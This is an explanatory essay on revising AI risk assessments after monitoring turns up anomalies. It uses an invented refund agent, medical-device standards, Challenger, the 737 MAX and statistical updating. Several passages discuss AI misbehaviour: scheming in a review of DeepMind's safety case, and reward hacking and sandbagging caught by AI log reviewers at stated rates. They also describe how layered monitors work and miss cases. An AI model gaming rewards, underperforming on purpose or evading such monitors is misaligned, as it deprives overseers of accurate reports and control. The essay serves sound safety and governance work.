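# Reassessing AI risks and safeguards after monitoring finds something unexpected

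## Why does a risk assessment have to be reopened after a system is in use?

Organisations that build or use an artificial intelligence (AI) system usually judge its dangers before they put it into use. They record this judgement in a document called a risk assessment, which covers what could go wrong, how likely and how bad it would be, and whether the safeguards make the risk acceptable. Its writers have not yet seen real people use the system, so some of their predictions will turn out wrong. Reassessment means using new evidence to review the risk assessment and the safeguards and permissions based on it.

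In an invented example, an online shop uses an AI customer-service agent to answer complaints and pay refunds of up to $100. Larger refunds go to an employee. The shop's risk manager expects about one refund in 200 to go to a customer who isn't entitled to it, or about ten of the 2,000 refunds paid each month. Because the payment software should refuse anything above $100, those ten mistakes can cost the shop at most $1,000. This is the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. The head of customer service accepts it, and the agent starts work.

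Six weeks later, a clerk checking the evening's outgoing payments finds a $240 refund issued by the agent and cancels it before the money leaves. Her check is part of the shop's monitoring, which means collecting and checking evidence of how a system behaves while it is running. The refund is an anomaly, an observation that the current risk assessment did not predict, or predicted would be rarer or milder. It is also a near miss, an event that could have become an incident but did not. An incident is an event that caused harm or broke a safety or security boundary, and the shop would have had one if the money had gone out. That same evening, before anyone knows what went wrong, the shop has employees take over all refunds. Such immediate steps to limit harm are called containment. The risk manager had written into the assessment that any refund above $100 would return it to her for review.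 This is a trigger, a condition written down in advance that obliges someone to reopen the risk assessment.

Other bodies distinguish near misses from incidents differently. The OECD's *Name it to tame it*, which sets out definitions from an intergovernmental expert group, defines an "AI incident" as an event that causes actual harm, for instance to health, property or fundamental rights. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard". *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses a wider legal definition that includes imminent threats and violations of security policy. The definition matters because a shop that logs only events that caused a loss would have no entry for the $240, and nothing would prompt it to look at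 the agent again.

### What an anomaly is evidence against

The $1,000 figure depends on assumptions about at least four things: users, surroundings, the agent's capabilities and a safeguard. The risk manager assumed that most customers ask for refunds in good faith, that the shop sells at home in dollars, that the agent can recognise a refund above the limit and pass it on, and that the payment software refuses any such refund the agent fails to pass on. If the last three assumptions hold, no refund above $100 reaches the clerk's list. One did, so at least one of those three is false, but we can't tell which from this observation alone.

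Until someone finds out, the estimate can't rely on the limit. If the most expensive item in the shop costs $3,000, ten mistaken refunds could cost $30,000 a month, thirty times what the head of customer service agreed to. The shop lost no money on the cancelled refund, but the reason for letting the agent run no longer holds.

This reasoning works only if somebody wrote the assumptions down. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a risk register, the running list of identified risks, also document the scope and assumptions behind each entry, the methods used and every later change. If an entry reads only "refund risk: low", reviewers can't tell which assumption an anomaly contradicts. The paper also notes that developers have no standard way to list the outside components on which a modular AI system depends, which leaves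 blind spots where the components meet. The refund limit applies at one of these points, where the agent connects to the payment software.

A risk assessment can leave out much of the system that people end up using. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Six outside reviewers examined this one in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They modelled the system as a company would run it and identified eleven components, including memory, access control, the gateway to tools, safety monitors and the people who review the system's work. DeepMind's tests covered only the language model itself.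 The reviewers had to infer much of their model from public documents, so DeepMind may have a fuller one. Still, the safety case stated no assumptions about the other ten components that an anomaly in one of them could contradict.

### The eight steps of a reassessment

The work that follows an anomaly has eight steps. Most have close counterparts in cybersecurity, where organisations have long had to respond to unforeseen events.

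1. Detect. A person or a program notices something. Suspicious events in computer networks are so numerous that Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to let software filter them down to a number people can read. A filter reflects what its designers expected, though. A report of the shop's total refunds per month would never have shown the $240.

2. Triage. Someone checks that the event is real and estimates how serious and how urgent it is. Many anomalies are harmless: an employee might have entered the refund under the agent's account. Nelson and colleagues warn against handling cases in order of arrival, since staff are scarce and the worst case may come last.

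3. Contain. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a scale of responses that rises with severity, from additional logging through pausing the system, asking a person to confirm and blocking the action, up to isolating the system altogether. The shop chose a middle rung: the agent goes on answering complaints and employees pay the refunds. It helps to fix at the outset how long such a measure may last, because a stopgap that nobody reviews becomes a permanent safeguard that nobody assessed.

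4. Find the cause. The shop's engineer learns that two weeks before the clerk's discovery the shop began selling abroad. The payment software compares a refund with the limit only when the order is in dollars. That explains why nothing stopped the payment, but not why the agent tried to make it. The second answer lies in the agent's written instructions, which also mention dollars only. The engineer then makes a look-back review, a search of past records for earlier or similar events after one has been found. Three more refunds above the limit turn up, all of them paid, including one of $900 to a customer with no right to it. The near miss has led to an incident that nobody had noticed. Nelson and colleagues caution that a superficial search of this kind makes an incident look smaller than it is and can let it continue elsewhere.

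5. Revise the assessment. Foreign orders account for a tenth of refunds. Of the ten mistakes expected each month, nine therefore stay under the limit and one does not, which gives 9 × $100 + 1 × $3,000, or $3,900 a month for as long as the fault remains. The head of customer service has to accept or reject that figure. Her consent to $1,000 does not cover it.

6. Change safeguards or permissions. The engineer can repair the currency check and the instructions, or the shop can withdraw the agent's permission to refund foreign orders.

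7. Check that the change worked. Somebody attempts an oversized refund in every currency, on a test copy, and sees the software refuse it. Until then the repair is one more assumption.

8. Record it: what people saw, who decided what and when, and which assumption failed.

The steps don't have to follow a strict order. The 2012 edition of the American guidance put learning lessons last, after recovery. Incidents were fairly rare then, and most were over within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and Nelson and colleagues want organisations to share lessons as soon as they have them. Steps can also conflict. For example, an organisation that leaves a faulty system running learns more about the cause but risks more damage.

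AI researchers have studied the middle of this cycle less than the beginning. Ziosi and colleagues followed the outline of the international standard ISO 31000 and collected unsolved problems in risk planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. To keep the scope manageable, they left out monitoring and review, which run across all these stages.

### Repairing the fault and revising the rule

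The shop could stop once the currency check works. The limit holds again, the estimate returns to $1,000 and the agent goes back to paying refunds. Chris Argyris, an American scholar of organisations, called this kind of correction single-loop learning in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (1982). He compared it to a thermostat that turns the heat on or off to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. It corrects deviations from the setting, but nobody reconsiders the setting itself. In double-loop learning, which he described as "the thermostat questioning its order", people examine the objective or policy under which the error arose and change it if need be.

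In the shop, the second loop starts from the fact that the company entered foreign markets without any rule requiring someone to check whether its risk assessments still held. The shop adds a rule that whenever it changes where it sells, what it sells or which payment software it uses, the risk manager reopens every assessment the change affects. Suppose the shop has another AI agent, which orders stock under a spending cap that is also in dollars. Repairing the refund check does nothing for that agent, but the new rule makes the risk manager reopen its assessment before anything has gone wrong. The shop might also question the objective itself and ask whether software should pay refunds at all, which repairing the check would not lead it to do.

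Argyris held that organisations mostly do single-loop learning, and that managers design information systems, quality controls and audits to support it. He argued that errors become much harder to identify and correct when the underlying objectives need re-examination or when a person or department will get into trouble. He described a large newspaper whose top managers were locked in rivalry and insisted that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would cure it. A year after they had both, some errors had disappeared, but the more difficult ones remained, hidden inside the new system. A shop that responds to the $240 with a weekly report on large refunds runs a similar risk, because the report catches repeats of the last fault and gives everyone the impression that somebody is watching the agent.

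Argyris's general claim that organisations are bad at the second loop is open to question, because he and his associates did the great majority of the research on his models themselves, according to the profile *Chris Argyris*. The distinction between the loops is useful whether or not he was right about that. Some anomalies don't call for the second loop. If the shop had already had a sound rule about new markets and an employee had forgotten to apply it, rewriting the rule would have been wasted effort.

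### Who may run, stop and restart the system

Governance here means the arrangements that determine who may run a system, with which permissions and under whose authority, and who can stop or restart it. Every step of the cycle depends on these arrangements. The clerk could cancel one payment, but governance determined whether, at nine in the evening, she could also revoke the agent's permission to pay refunds or had to wait for a manager. Waiting costs more with every refund the agent pays overnight.

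Nelson and colleagues say an incident policy usually specifies which roles have the authority to disconnect or shut down equipment. Senior leaders may reserve the most serious decisions for themselves, such as shutting down a critical service, and contracts should define what an outside supplier may do on its own. The reviewers of the DeepMind safety case separate three human roles: a person who sets the system's task, a person who examines its output or alerts, and a person who can block its actions, revoke its access or take it offline. Restarting a system requires as much care as stopping it. Putting the agent back on refunds means accepting the revised residual risk, so the head of customer service, who accepted the original risk, should make that decision, not the engineer who repaired the check.

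*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a document with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its current task requires. It also recommends that people be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse a system's actions. Under its division of responsibilities, developers build the stopping mechanism where the AI system cannot tamper with it, and the organisation that deploys the system decides when to intervene. Whoever controls the environment in which the system runs has to undo its effects where necessary, which in the shop's case means getting the $900 back.

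### AI agents and safety frameworks

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or other software. The underlying model is typically a form of general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A plain chatbot produces text and a person decides what to do with it, whereas a shop's agent can read a complaint, look up the order, work out an amount and instruct the payment software to send the money. The *Singapore Consensus* warns that, because agents can also retain information between sessions and take in outside material, an agent in operation may no longer behave as it did when an organisation approved it. An assumption about an agent can therefore stop being true even if nobody has changed the model.

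The companies that develop the most capable models also publish safety frameworks, which link their models' capabilities and risks to required safeguards. Most set capability thresholds, under which the company must apply certain protections once a model reaches a certain level of performance in a dangerous field. Ziosi and colleagues note that these thresholds use capability as a stand-in for risk, whereas older safety practice estimates the likelihood and severity of harm directly, as the shop did. The $240 refund showed that a loss was more likely than the shop had thought, but the agent had not become more capable, so a rule tied to capability alone would not have required a response. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found a similar gap at Google DeepMind, which had committed to updating its risk domains and capability levels at least once a year but had no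 formal mechanism for adding risks discovered after deployment to its risk modelling.

A safety case can show when to reopen a risk assessment if it states the conditions under which its argument stops holding. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* calls for triggers, such as a model update or a change in the scope of use, and for a process that feeds anomalies and near misses back into the estimate of residual risk. DeepMind's case was to cover "immediate successors" of the model for four months, a limit the reviewers called informal because it was not tied to anything measurable. They wrote that without a way to keep it valid, even a well-constructed case "degrades silently" as the system and its surroundings change.

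## How do older safety-critical industries reopen an assessment?

Medical-device makers, airlines and nuclear plants had to keep risk assessments up to date long before AI companies did, and they have written rules for doing so. The most general are in ISO 31000, the guidelines for organisations of every kind that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published as *Risk management* (2018). Under these guidelines, an organisation plans its monitoring and review in advance, names the people responsible and carries out the work at every stage of managing a risk. It records the risk that remains after safeguards are in place and keeps monitoring it, because safeguards "might not produce the expected outcomes" and can introduce new risks. If a risk exceeds the agreed limits, managers can add safeguards, order more analysis or reconsider their objectives. Argyris would have called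 the last of these double-loop learning.

The guidelines fit almost any organisation because they leave the hard choices to it. They don't list events that require an assessment to be reopened, and they set no deadline. They also let an organisation amend its risk criteria, the limits on how much risk it will take. That is sensible if the first limits were guesswork, but it also means a manager who has just exceeded a limit can raise it.

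Medical-device manufacturers follow a stricter standard, ISO 14971. ISO (2019) issued the current edition and confirmed it in March 2025. Manufacturers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, although they choose the levels themselves. BSI's *Production, post-production and the new ISO 14971*, a summary from Britain's national standards body, sets out their duties after a device goes on sale. A manufacturer must seek information from users, suppliers and makers of similar products, not just wait for complaints. It then checks whether a hazard has appeared that nobody had identified, whether an estimated risk is no longer acceptable, whether the benefits still outweigh the overall residual risk, and whether the state of the art has changed. A device that has hurt no one can therefore fail its review if a competitor has brought out a safer one. The 2000 edition's much shorter clause,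 reproduced in Outsourced Pharma's *Closing The Loop On Risk Management With ISO 14971:2019*, ended with a catch-all for any case in which "the original assessment is otherwise invalidated".

After any of these findings, the manufacturer reviews its earlier decisions as well as the faulty part. Suppose the maker of an infusion pump, which delivers a drug at a set rate, expected one overdose in a million uses, and hospitals report four in the first million. The maker reassesses that risk and decides whether the pumps already in hospitals need attention. It must also work out how the finding affects its earlier risk assessments. If it left out a second alarm because it expected overdoses to be so rare, it has to reconsider that decision, even though no hospital has complained about alarms.

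Nuclear plants and airlines put more effort into collecting reports of small events. US federal rules require nuclear operators to correct faults promptly. When a fault is significant, operators must also find the cause, prevent a repetition and report to management. Plant staff enter faults and near misses in a corrective action programme, where each entry stays open until someone has dealt with it. Airlines collect reports of near misses through safety management systems, which encourage crews and mechanics to report their own mistakes.

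A log of this kind is only as useful as its standard for closing a problem. NASA, the US space agency, kept one for the space shuttle, and the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident describes how it was supposed to work. Engineers normally closed a problem after putting a corrective action in place and verifying it. Under a 1980 rule, an open problem in a critical part barred the next launch unless engineers had grounds to conclude that the problem would not occur on that flight.

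### Leveson's control loop

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a general account of how such arrangements break down. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, she wanted explanations of accidents to go beyond assigning blame and include social and organisational causes. Her model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control.

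In a control loop, a controller, which may be a person, an organisation or a program, has a model of the current state of a process and how it will respond to actions. The controller uses the model to choose an action. The action changes the process, instruments or people report the result, and the controller corrects its model before acting again. If the reports are missing, wrong, late or ignored, the model becomes less accurate, and the controller keeps choosing actions that would have suited earlier conditions.

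In the invented shop, the risk manager's model of the payment software was wrong from the day the shop began selling abroad, but she didn't receive the first report until two weeks later. The shop had 2,000 refunds a month, a tenth of them foreign, so the agent handled about 90 foreign refunds without a working limit before anyone noticed. A daily check would have cut that to about seven. The potential harm from a wrong model grows with the delay in noticing the error multiplied by the rate at which the system acts, so a review cycle that is fast enough for one system can be far too slow for another.

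Nothing in the shop broke, since the payment software ran exactly as its programmers had written it. Leveson considers this typical of modern accidents. She told the trade magazine Control that they increasingly happen "even though nothing failed", because the problem lies in the design and in how components interact. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and assume a set of accident causes that is no longer complete. One such tool is the fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to combinations of failed parts.

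STAMP is more useful before an accident, when an organisation can ask who needs to know that an assumption has failed, who would tell them and how soon. It is easy to fit to an accident afterwards, because with hindsight an analyst can always find a missing report. Control loops also form a hierarchy, in which a manager controls the agent, a director controls the manager and a regulator controls the company. Each of them can have a wrong model of the level below.

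### Challenger

Crews built each of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters by stacking cylindrical steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup to the first. Neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. In a 1977 test the joint opened under pressure, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted that it would close. A NASA engineer, Leon Ray, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable".

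On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into the primary O-ring in a booster joint. Nobody entered the damage in the problem log or raised it at the top-level review for the next flight. A year later, managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center accepted that the backup ring could not be relied on once the joint had opened, and they reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the vehicle. Shuttle rules required a backup, so a senior official waived the requirement in March 1983, less than a week before a launch. Even after this formal change, several managers still believed that the backup would work in all but extreme cases, and some documents carried the old classification for years.

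Two more rings burned in February 1984, although the original design had allowed for no erosion. Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had held pressure in the laboratory. Because of this margin of about 5 per cent, the problem was logged as no obstacle to future launches.

A test meant to confirm that the seals worked was making the problem worse. Before each flight, technicians checked the seals by forcing air into the joint, and they had raised the pressure from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch to be sure of detecting a bad one. The air blew holes in the protective putty, and during launch hot gas shot through the holes onto the seals. NASA had found one anomaly in the field joints, which connect the booster segments, in the first nine flights. After the pressure was raised, it found them on more than half of flights. Engineers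 at both organisations knew of the connection but kept the higher pressure because they wanted the assurance of the test.

In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its joints at 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the coldest until then, and soot got past two primary O-rings in the field joints. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made such leaks more likely and that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". By the top-level review, an 18-page briefing had shrunk to a single chart that did not mention temperature.

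A flight in April did even more damage. When engineers opened the joint between booster and nozzle on 25 June, eight weeks after launch, they found that the primary ring had never sealed. It had eroded by 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum, and the backup had begun to burn. Another shuttle had flown in the meantime. NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row. He attributed the failure to a leak test done at too low a pressure, which NASA had since raised. Sally Ride, the astronaut on the Presidential Commission, pointed out to him that the same kind of calculation supported the field joints, so if it had failed for the nozzle, it was suspect there too.

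In December Marshall asked Thiokol to clear long-standing problems from the log. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, proposed closing the O-ring problem while a task force was still looking for a remedy. When the Commission asked him why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986. Mulloy later called the entry an error, but it kept the launch constraint from coming up as an open item at Challenger's readiness review.

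The evening before Challenger's launch on 28 January, when the forecast was for a much colder morning, managers compared the temperatures of earlier flights with O-ring damage. The temperatures ranged from 53 to 75 degrees and showed no pattern, but the managers had left out the flights without damage. With those included, field joints had O-ring damage on three of 20 flights at 66 degrees or above and on all four at 63 or below. Challenger's joints were at 31 degrees at liftoff. One of its field joints leaked, and all seven people on board died.

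### Normalisation of deviance

The Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risks because they "got away with it last time". The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to study misconduct when she took up the case. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she found in the archives that NASA had a clear decision procedure and consistently followed it. She called what had happened the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to treat a departure from expected performance as normal through a series of decisions that each seem reasonable at the time.

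The warnings looked much less clear at the time than they do now. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains that a flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, so engineers believed their latest repair had worked. When something worse happened, the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Thiokol, for example, described the cold of January 1985 as the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Once damage was frequent, people took it as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted.

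NASA's review process was adversarial, had four tiers and was open to all. According to Vaughan, it failed to reverse the decisions because everyone above the project groups depended on those groups for data and analysis. The groups' conclusion moved up through each review and became the starting point for the next. She calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the organisation's structure hid the seriousness of the problem without anyone having to conceal it.

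The shuttle had anomalies on many parts on every mission, so NASA could not have stopped flying for each one. It did halt flights for plainly dangerous faults, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. Vaughan's account is about ambiguous faults that the shuttle seemed to tolerate and that the schedule left no time to analyze thoroughly.

The dispute over causes matters because each view leads to different remedies. After 1986 the managers responsible moved to other posts or retired early, and NASA improved its anomaly records and trend analysis. It did not give its new safety office the direct authority that the Commission had called for, and safety staff at the individual centres still got their funding from the activities they oversaw. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, to insulating foam that had been coming loose for years. Vaughan takes the second loss as evidence that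 the causes lay in the organisation. The board that investigated Columbia agreed, but she worked on its staff, so its agreement is not independent support. Her view is plausible, since new managers and procedures had not been enough. But budget decisions by the White House and Congress had also undone some of the improvements, so nobody can say what the full reform would have achieved.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

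The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) faced a similar decision with far better information. On 29 October 2018, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, and flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed it down. The pilots had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had kept it out of their manuals with the FAA's consent. Eight days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond to such a malfunction, though it had already concluded that the permanent remedy was a redesign.

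On 3 December FAA engineers estimated that if pilots had the directive but MCAS stayed as it was, there would be more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's estimated 30-year life, with over 2,900 deaths (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020). They assumed that the fleet would eventually reach 4,800 aircraft and that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS misfired. An FAA review board in Seattle considered the analysis on 11 December. The FAA expected Boeing's new software by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying.

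The estimate of fifteen crashes covered the fleet's whole life, but the immediate question was what might happen before July. A rough calculation, which is not the FAA's, shows how the risk until then could have looked tolerable without grounding the fleet. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, they would accumulate 144,000 aircraft-years, so fifteen crashes would mean one for every 9,600 aircraft-years. The fleet reached 387 aircraft in early 2019. That many aircraft flying for seven and a half months add up to about 240 aircraft-years, which gives a chance of roughly one in 40 of a crash before the repair. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because the fleet would grow gradually and fly fewer than 144,000 aircraft-years in all. The result is also proportional to the assumed failure rate of pilots. If half of them failed instead of one in 100, the same calculation would predict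 more than one crash before July.

Boeing had evidence against the one-in-100 figure. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to react to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the outcome "catastrophic". FAA guidance allows four seconds. Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents but has found no record of telling the FAA. A single session cannot establish a failure rate, and the Lion Air crew had flown without the directive. Still, the whole estimate depended on the one-in-100 figure, and both cases suggested that the real failure rate was higher.

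Exposure grew during the wait because Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the Lion Air crash and the following March, enlarging the fleet by more than half. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in strikingly similar circumstances, killing 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the model.

The FAA's safety chief, Ali Bahrami, defended the decision by saying that pilots are part of the system and that work on the redesign had begun at once. He also said he did not know the details of the risk analysis. The agency's head, Stephen Dickson, testified that the FAA had not known the root cause, then confirmed in writing that it knew after the first crash that a faulty sensor had given MCAS false readings. The FAA would not tell the House Committee which of its senior officials had known of the analysis. Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote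 the report, and its tone is accusatory, but the crash estimate comes from the FAA's own documents.

Boeing had missed an earlier chance to reopen its assessment. It had already completed its analysis of single and multiple failures when it redesigned MCAS during flight testing, and it did not repeat the analysis. The shop made the same mistake when it expanded abroad without checking its refund limit. Boeing reviewed the MCAS matter in December 2018 and found "no process violation", and in early 2019 the FAA found no breach of its regulations. In Leveson's terms, three controllers had wrong models at the same time: the software had a wrong model of the aircraft's angle, the pilots had a wrong model of the software, and the FAA had a wrong model of the pilots.

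### Applying the lessons to AI

Both agencies had monitoring and people with the authority to stop the flights. NASA had inspected its boosters from the beginning, and the FAA had a new risk estimate within five weeks of the first crash. But in both cases, permission to fly continued by default while engineers worked on a repair, even if the repair was late. NASA had wanted an answer on the O-rings by May 1984 and received the final version in August 1985, after eight more flights. An expiry date would have forced someone to decide again whether to keep flying and to defend that decision. AI developers can adopt this rule unchanged, because it doesn't depend on knowing how the system might fail.

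Other methods from these industries depend on conditions that AI mostly lacks, such as a stable design. The infusion pump in a hospital is much the same product as the one in the manufacturer's risk file, so a year of reports can help predict the next year's problems. DeepMind's safety case, by contrast, had a four-month limit. When a developer replaces a model, part of the operating record concerns a system that no longer exists, and the developer has to show which of the old assumptions still hold. ISO 14971's requirement that manufacturers trace a finding through their earlier decisions is the right principle for this, but AI developers will have to apply it far more often.

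Known failure modes are even scarcer. The FAA could calculate a crash rate because it knew the sequence in which a sensor fails, the software reacts, and the pilot does or doesn't recover. Even then, one wrong input could invalidate the result. Nobody has a complete list of such sequences for an AI agent with access to many tools, so a precise figure for its residual risk is less useful than the FAA's was. Leveson's approach suits AI agents better, since an analyst can look for missing feedback without knowing how often anything fails. But a diagram of a control loop can still omit the connection that matters, just as the shop's risk manager never thought of currencies.

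AI's operating record is more like the space shuttle's than the 737's. The shuttle had flown only 24 times before Challenger's last mission. NASA declared it operational after four test flights, although Vaughan regards it as experimental throughout. AI developers can collect far more runs than NASA had flights, but even a million runs under familiar conditions provide little evidence about unfamiliar ones, and none of NASA's earlier shuttle launches had taken place at 31 degrees. Developers do have one advantage over the managers who met on the eve of the launch, because software can automatically record every run, including uneventful ones like the flights missing from the managers' temperature comparison.

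Normalisation of deviance is probably the problem that carries over most directly to AI, because it requires only frequent anomalies, a schedule to meet and a series of good outcomes. Reviewers can guard against it by comparing each new anomaly with what the original assessment allowed, as well as with what the last review accepted. The space shuttle's original assessment allowed no O-ring erosion, but erosion first occurred on the shuttle's second flight.

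## When is an anomaly strong enough evidence to act on?

An anomaly can lead an organisation to investigate it, contain the system, or revise the risk assessment. These decisions require different amounts of evidence because the consequences of a mistake differ. A needless investigation wastes an employee's time, while a needless pause stops useful work. Revising the assessment changes what the organisation permits from then on, so it requires a confirmed event and usually an estimate of how often such events happen. An organisation that demands the same proof for all three will either start investigating too late or shut its system down over false alarms.

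Suppose a software company runs an AI agent that maintains its customers' databases and completes 200,000 tasks a month. In its risk assessment, the company assumes the agent will take one serious unauthorised action per 100,000 tasks, such as deleting records nobody asked it to delete. The company therefore expects about two such actions in the first month, but it sees six.

### Six events instead of two

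Six events could be bad luck when the average is two. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each count when events are rare, independent and happen at a steady average rate. If the average is m, the probability of exactly k events is e^(−m) × m^k / k!. With an average of two, the probabilities of zero to five events are 13.5, 27.1, 27.1, 18.0, 9.0 and 3.6 per cent. These add up to 98.3 per cent, so the probability of six or more is about 1.7 per cent.

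If the assessment is right, a month this bad should happen about once in five years. That is ample reason to investigate. But the calculation assumes that the assessment is right, so it can't show how likely that is. The 1.7 per cent figure is often misread as the chance that the assessment is right.

The investigator should first check whether the six events were independent. If one badly worded instruction led the agent to delete six customers' records in a single afternoon, the company has had one failure with six consequences, and the Poisson figure doesn't apply. The failure may still be serious, but the remedy is to correct the instruction and look for others like it.

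The number of tasks, 200,000, matters as much as the number of deletions. Suppose the company had run 600,000 tasks and logged only a third of them, while customers reported deletions from all of them. The assessment would then have predicted six deletions, so six would not be unusual. Counting too many tasks is more dangerous than counting too few. If the agent had permission to delete records in only 20,000 of its tasks, all six deletions happened among those, at a rate of 30 per 100,000. This higher rate would not show up in the overall average until the company extended the permission to more tasks. People outside a company often know only the number of bad events, so they can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is.

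### Revising the estimate

To revise the assumed rate, the company has to combine the new count with what it believed before. One standard method describes the earlier belief with a gamma distribution, whose shape parameter works like a number of events already seen and whose rate parameter works like the number of tasks in which they occurred. A shape of 1 and a rate of 100,000 tasks give the assumed average of 1.0 per 100,000, with about as much confidence as if the company had seen one event in 100,000 tasks.

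When the new counts follow a Poisson distribution, the update is just addition. The shape becomes 1 + 6 = 7, the rate becomes 100,000 + 200,000 = 300,000 tasks, and the new average is 7 / 300,000, or about 2.3 per 100,000. Under the updated distribution, there is a 90 per cent probability that the true rate is between 1.1 and 3.9 per 100,000. The probability that it exceeds the assumed 1.0 has risen from 37 to 97 per cent.

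The result depends on how firmly the company held its earlier belief. If it had started with a shape of 10 and a rate of one million tasks, the average would also have been 1.0, but the same six events would have raised it only to 1.3. That is reasonable if the company had run a million comparable tests and seen ten events. If somebody made the million up, the calculation gives a guess too much weight against the new evidence. The company should therefore record both parameters in the original assessment, so that nobody can choose them later to suit the result.

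The calculation so far assumes that the monitor catches every serious action. If it catches only half, watching 200,000 tasks is as informative as watching 100,000 perfectly. The rate parameter becomes 200,000 instead of 300,000, and the estimate rises to 7 / 200,000, or 3.5 per 100,000. At that rate the company should expect seven serious actions a month, but whoever accepted the residual risk agreed to two. The company can measure the catch rate by planting known examples in the logs and counting how many the monitor finds, but planted examples may be easier to spot than real ones.

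### Why most alarms are false

The six events were confirmed cases, whereas a monitor's alarms have to be investigated to find out which are real. Suppose the company installs a better monitor that catches 90 per cent of serious actions and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of harmless tasks. Over five months the agent completes one million tasks, and at the originally assumed rate ten of them involve a serious action. The monitor catches nine of the ten, but it also raises about 1,000 false alarms (0.1 per cent of 999,990 harmless tasks). Less than 1 per cent of the roughly 1,009 alarms are real.

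A reviewer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. People who almost always find nothing begin to check less carefully, or stop checking, which is known as alarm fatigue. If tired reviewers dismiss a third of the real alarms, the company acts on only six serious actions out of ten, even though its monitor catches nine. The workload also grows with use. At ten minutes each, 1,009 alarms take 168 hours to review. One person can manage that over five months, but a company that runs a million tasks a day would need 21 people working eight-hour days to keep up.

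OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI models reviewed the logs of other agents. The reviewers caught about 98 per cent of reward hacking, in which an agent games the measure of success instead of doing the task, but they raised three false alarms for every two real catches. Two real alarms in five is far better than nine in 1,009, but the share would be much lower on logs in which misbehaviour is rare. The reviewers also caught 71 to 81 per cent of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, but all of those cases were synthetic.

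Tiered triage reduces the load by running a check that uses few resources on every task and more intensive checks only on the suspicious ones. Suppose a second check passes on 90 per cent of the real alarms and 5 per cent of the false ones. About eight real and 50 false alarms then reach a person, so about one in seven is real. However, the two checks together miss about two serious actions in ten, whereas the first alone missed one. The gain also disappears if both checks make the same mistakes, as two language models reading the same log might.

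OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes such a system for the company's internal use of its models. It has four automated layers before human responders: probes that read a model's internal activity, a model that reviews the work, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation.

### When to pause before the cause is known

A person who receives an alarm may have to decide within minutes whether to pause the agent, long before anyone can revise the risk estimate. Suppose pausing causes a loss C whether or not the alarm is real, and prevents a loss L if the alarm is real, which has probability p. A simple rule is that the company should pause the agent when p exceeds C / L, because the expected loss prevented, p × L, is then greater than C.

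If stopping the agent for an afternoon costs $2,000 in delayed work, and stopping a real run of deletions averts a $100,000 loss, then a stop is justified when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 2 per cent. A raw alarm from the company's monitor has a 0.9 per cent chance of being real, which is too low, but an alarm that has survived the second check has a 14 per cent chance, which is high enough. If the company can withdraw only the permission to delete records, at a cost of $200, the threshold falls to 0.2 per cent and even a raw alarm is enough. Spending $10 of an employee's time on an alarm is justified above 0.01 per cent, provided the employee can act before the damage is done.

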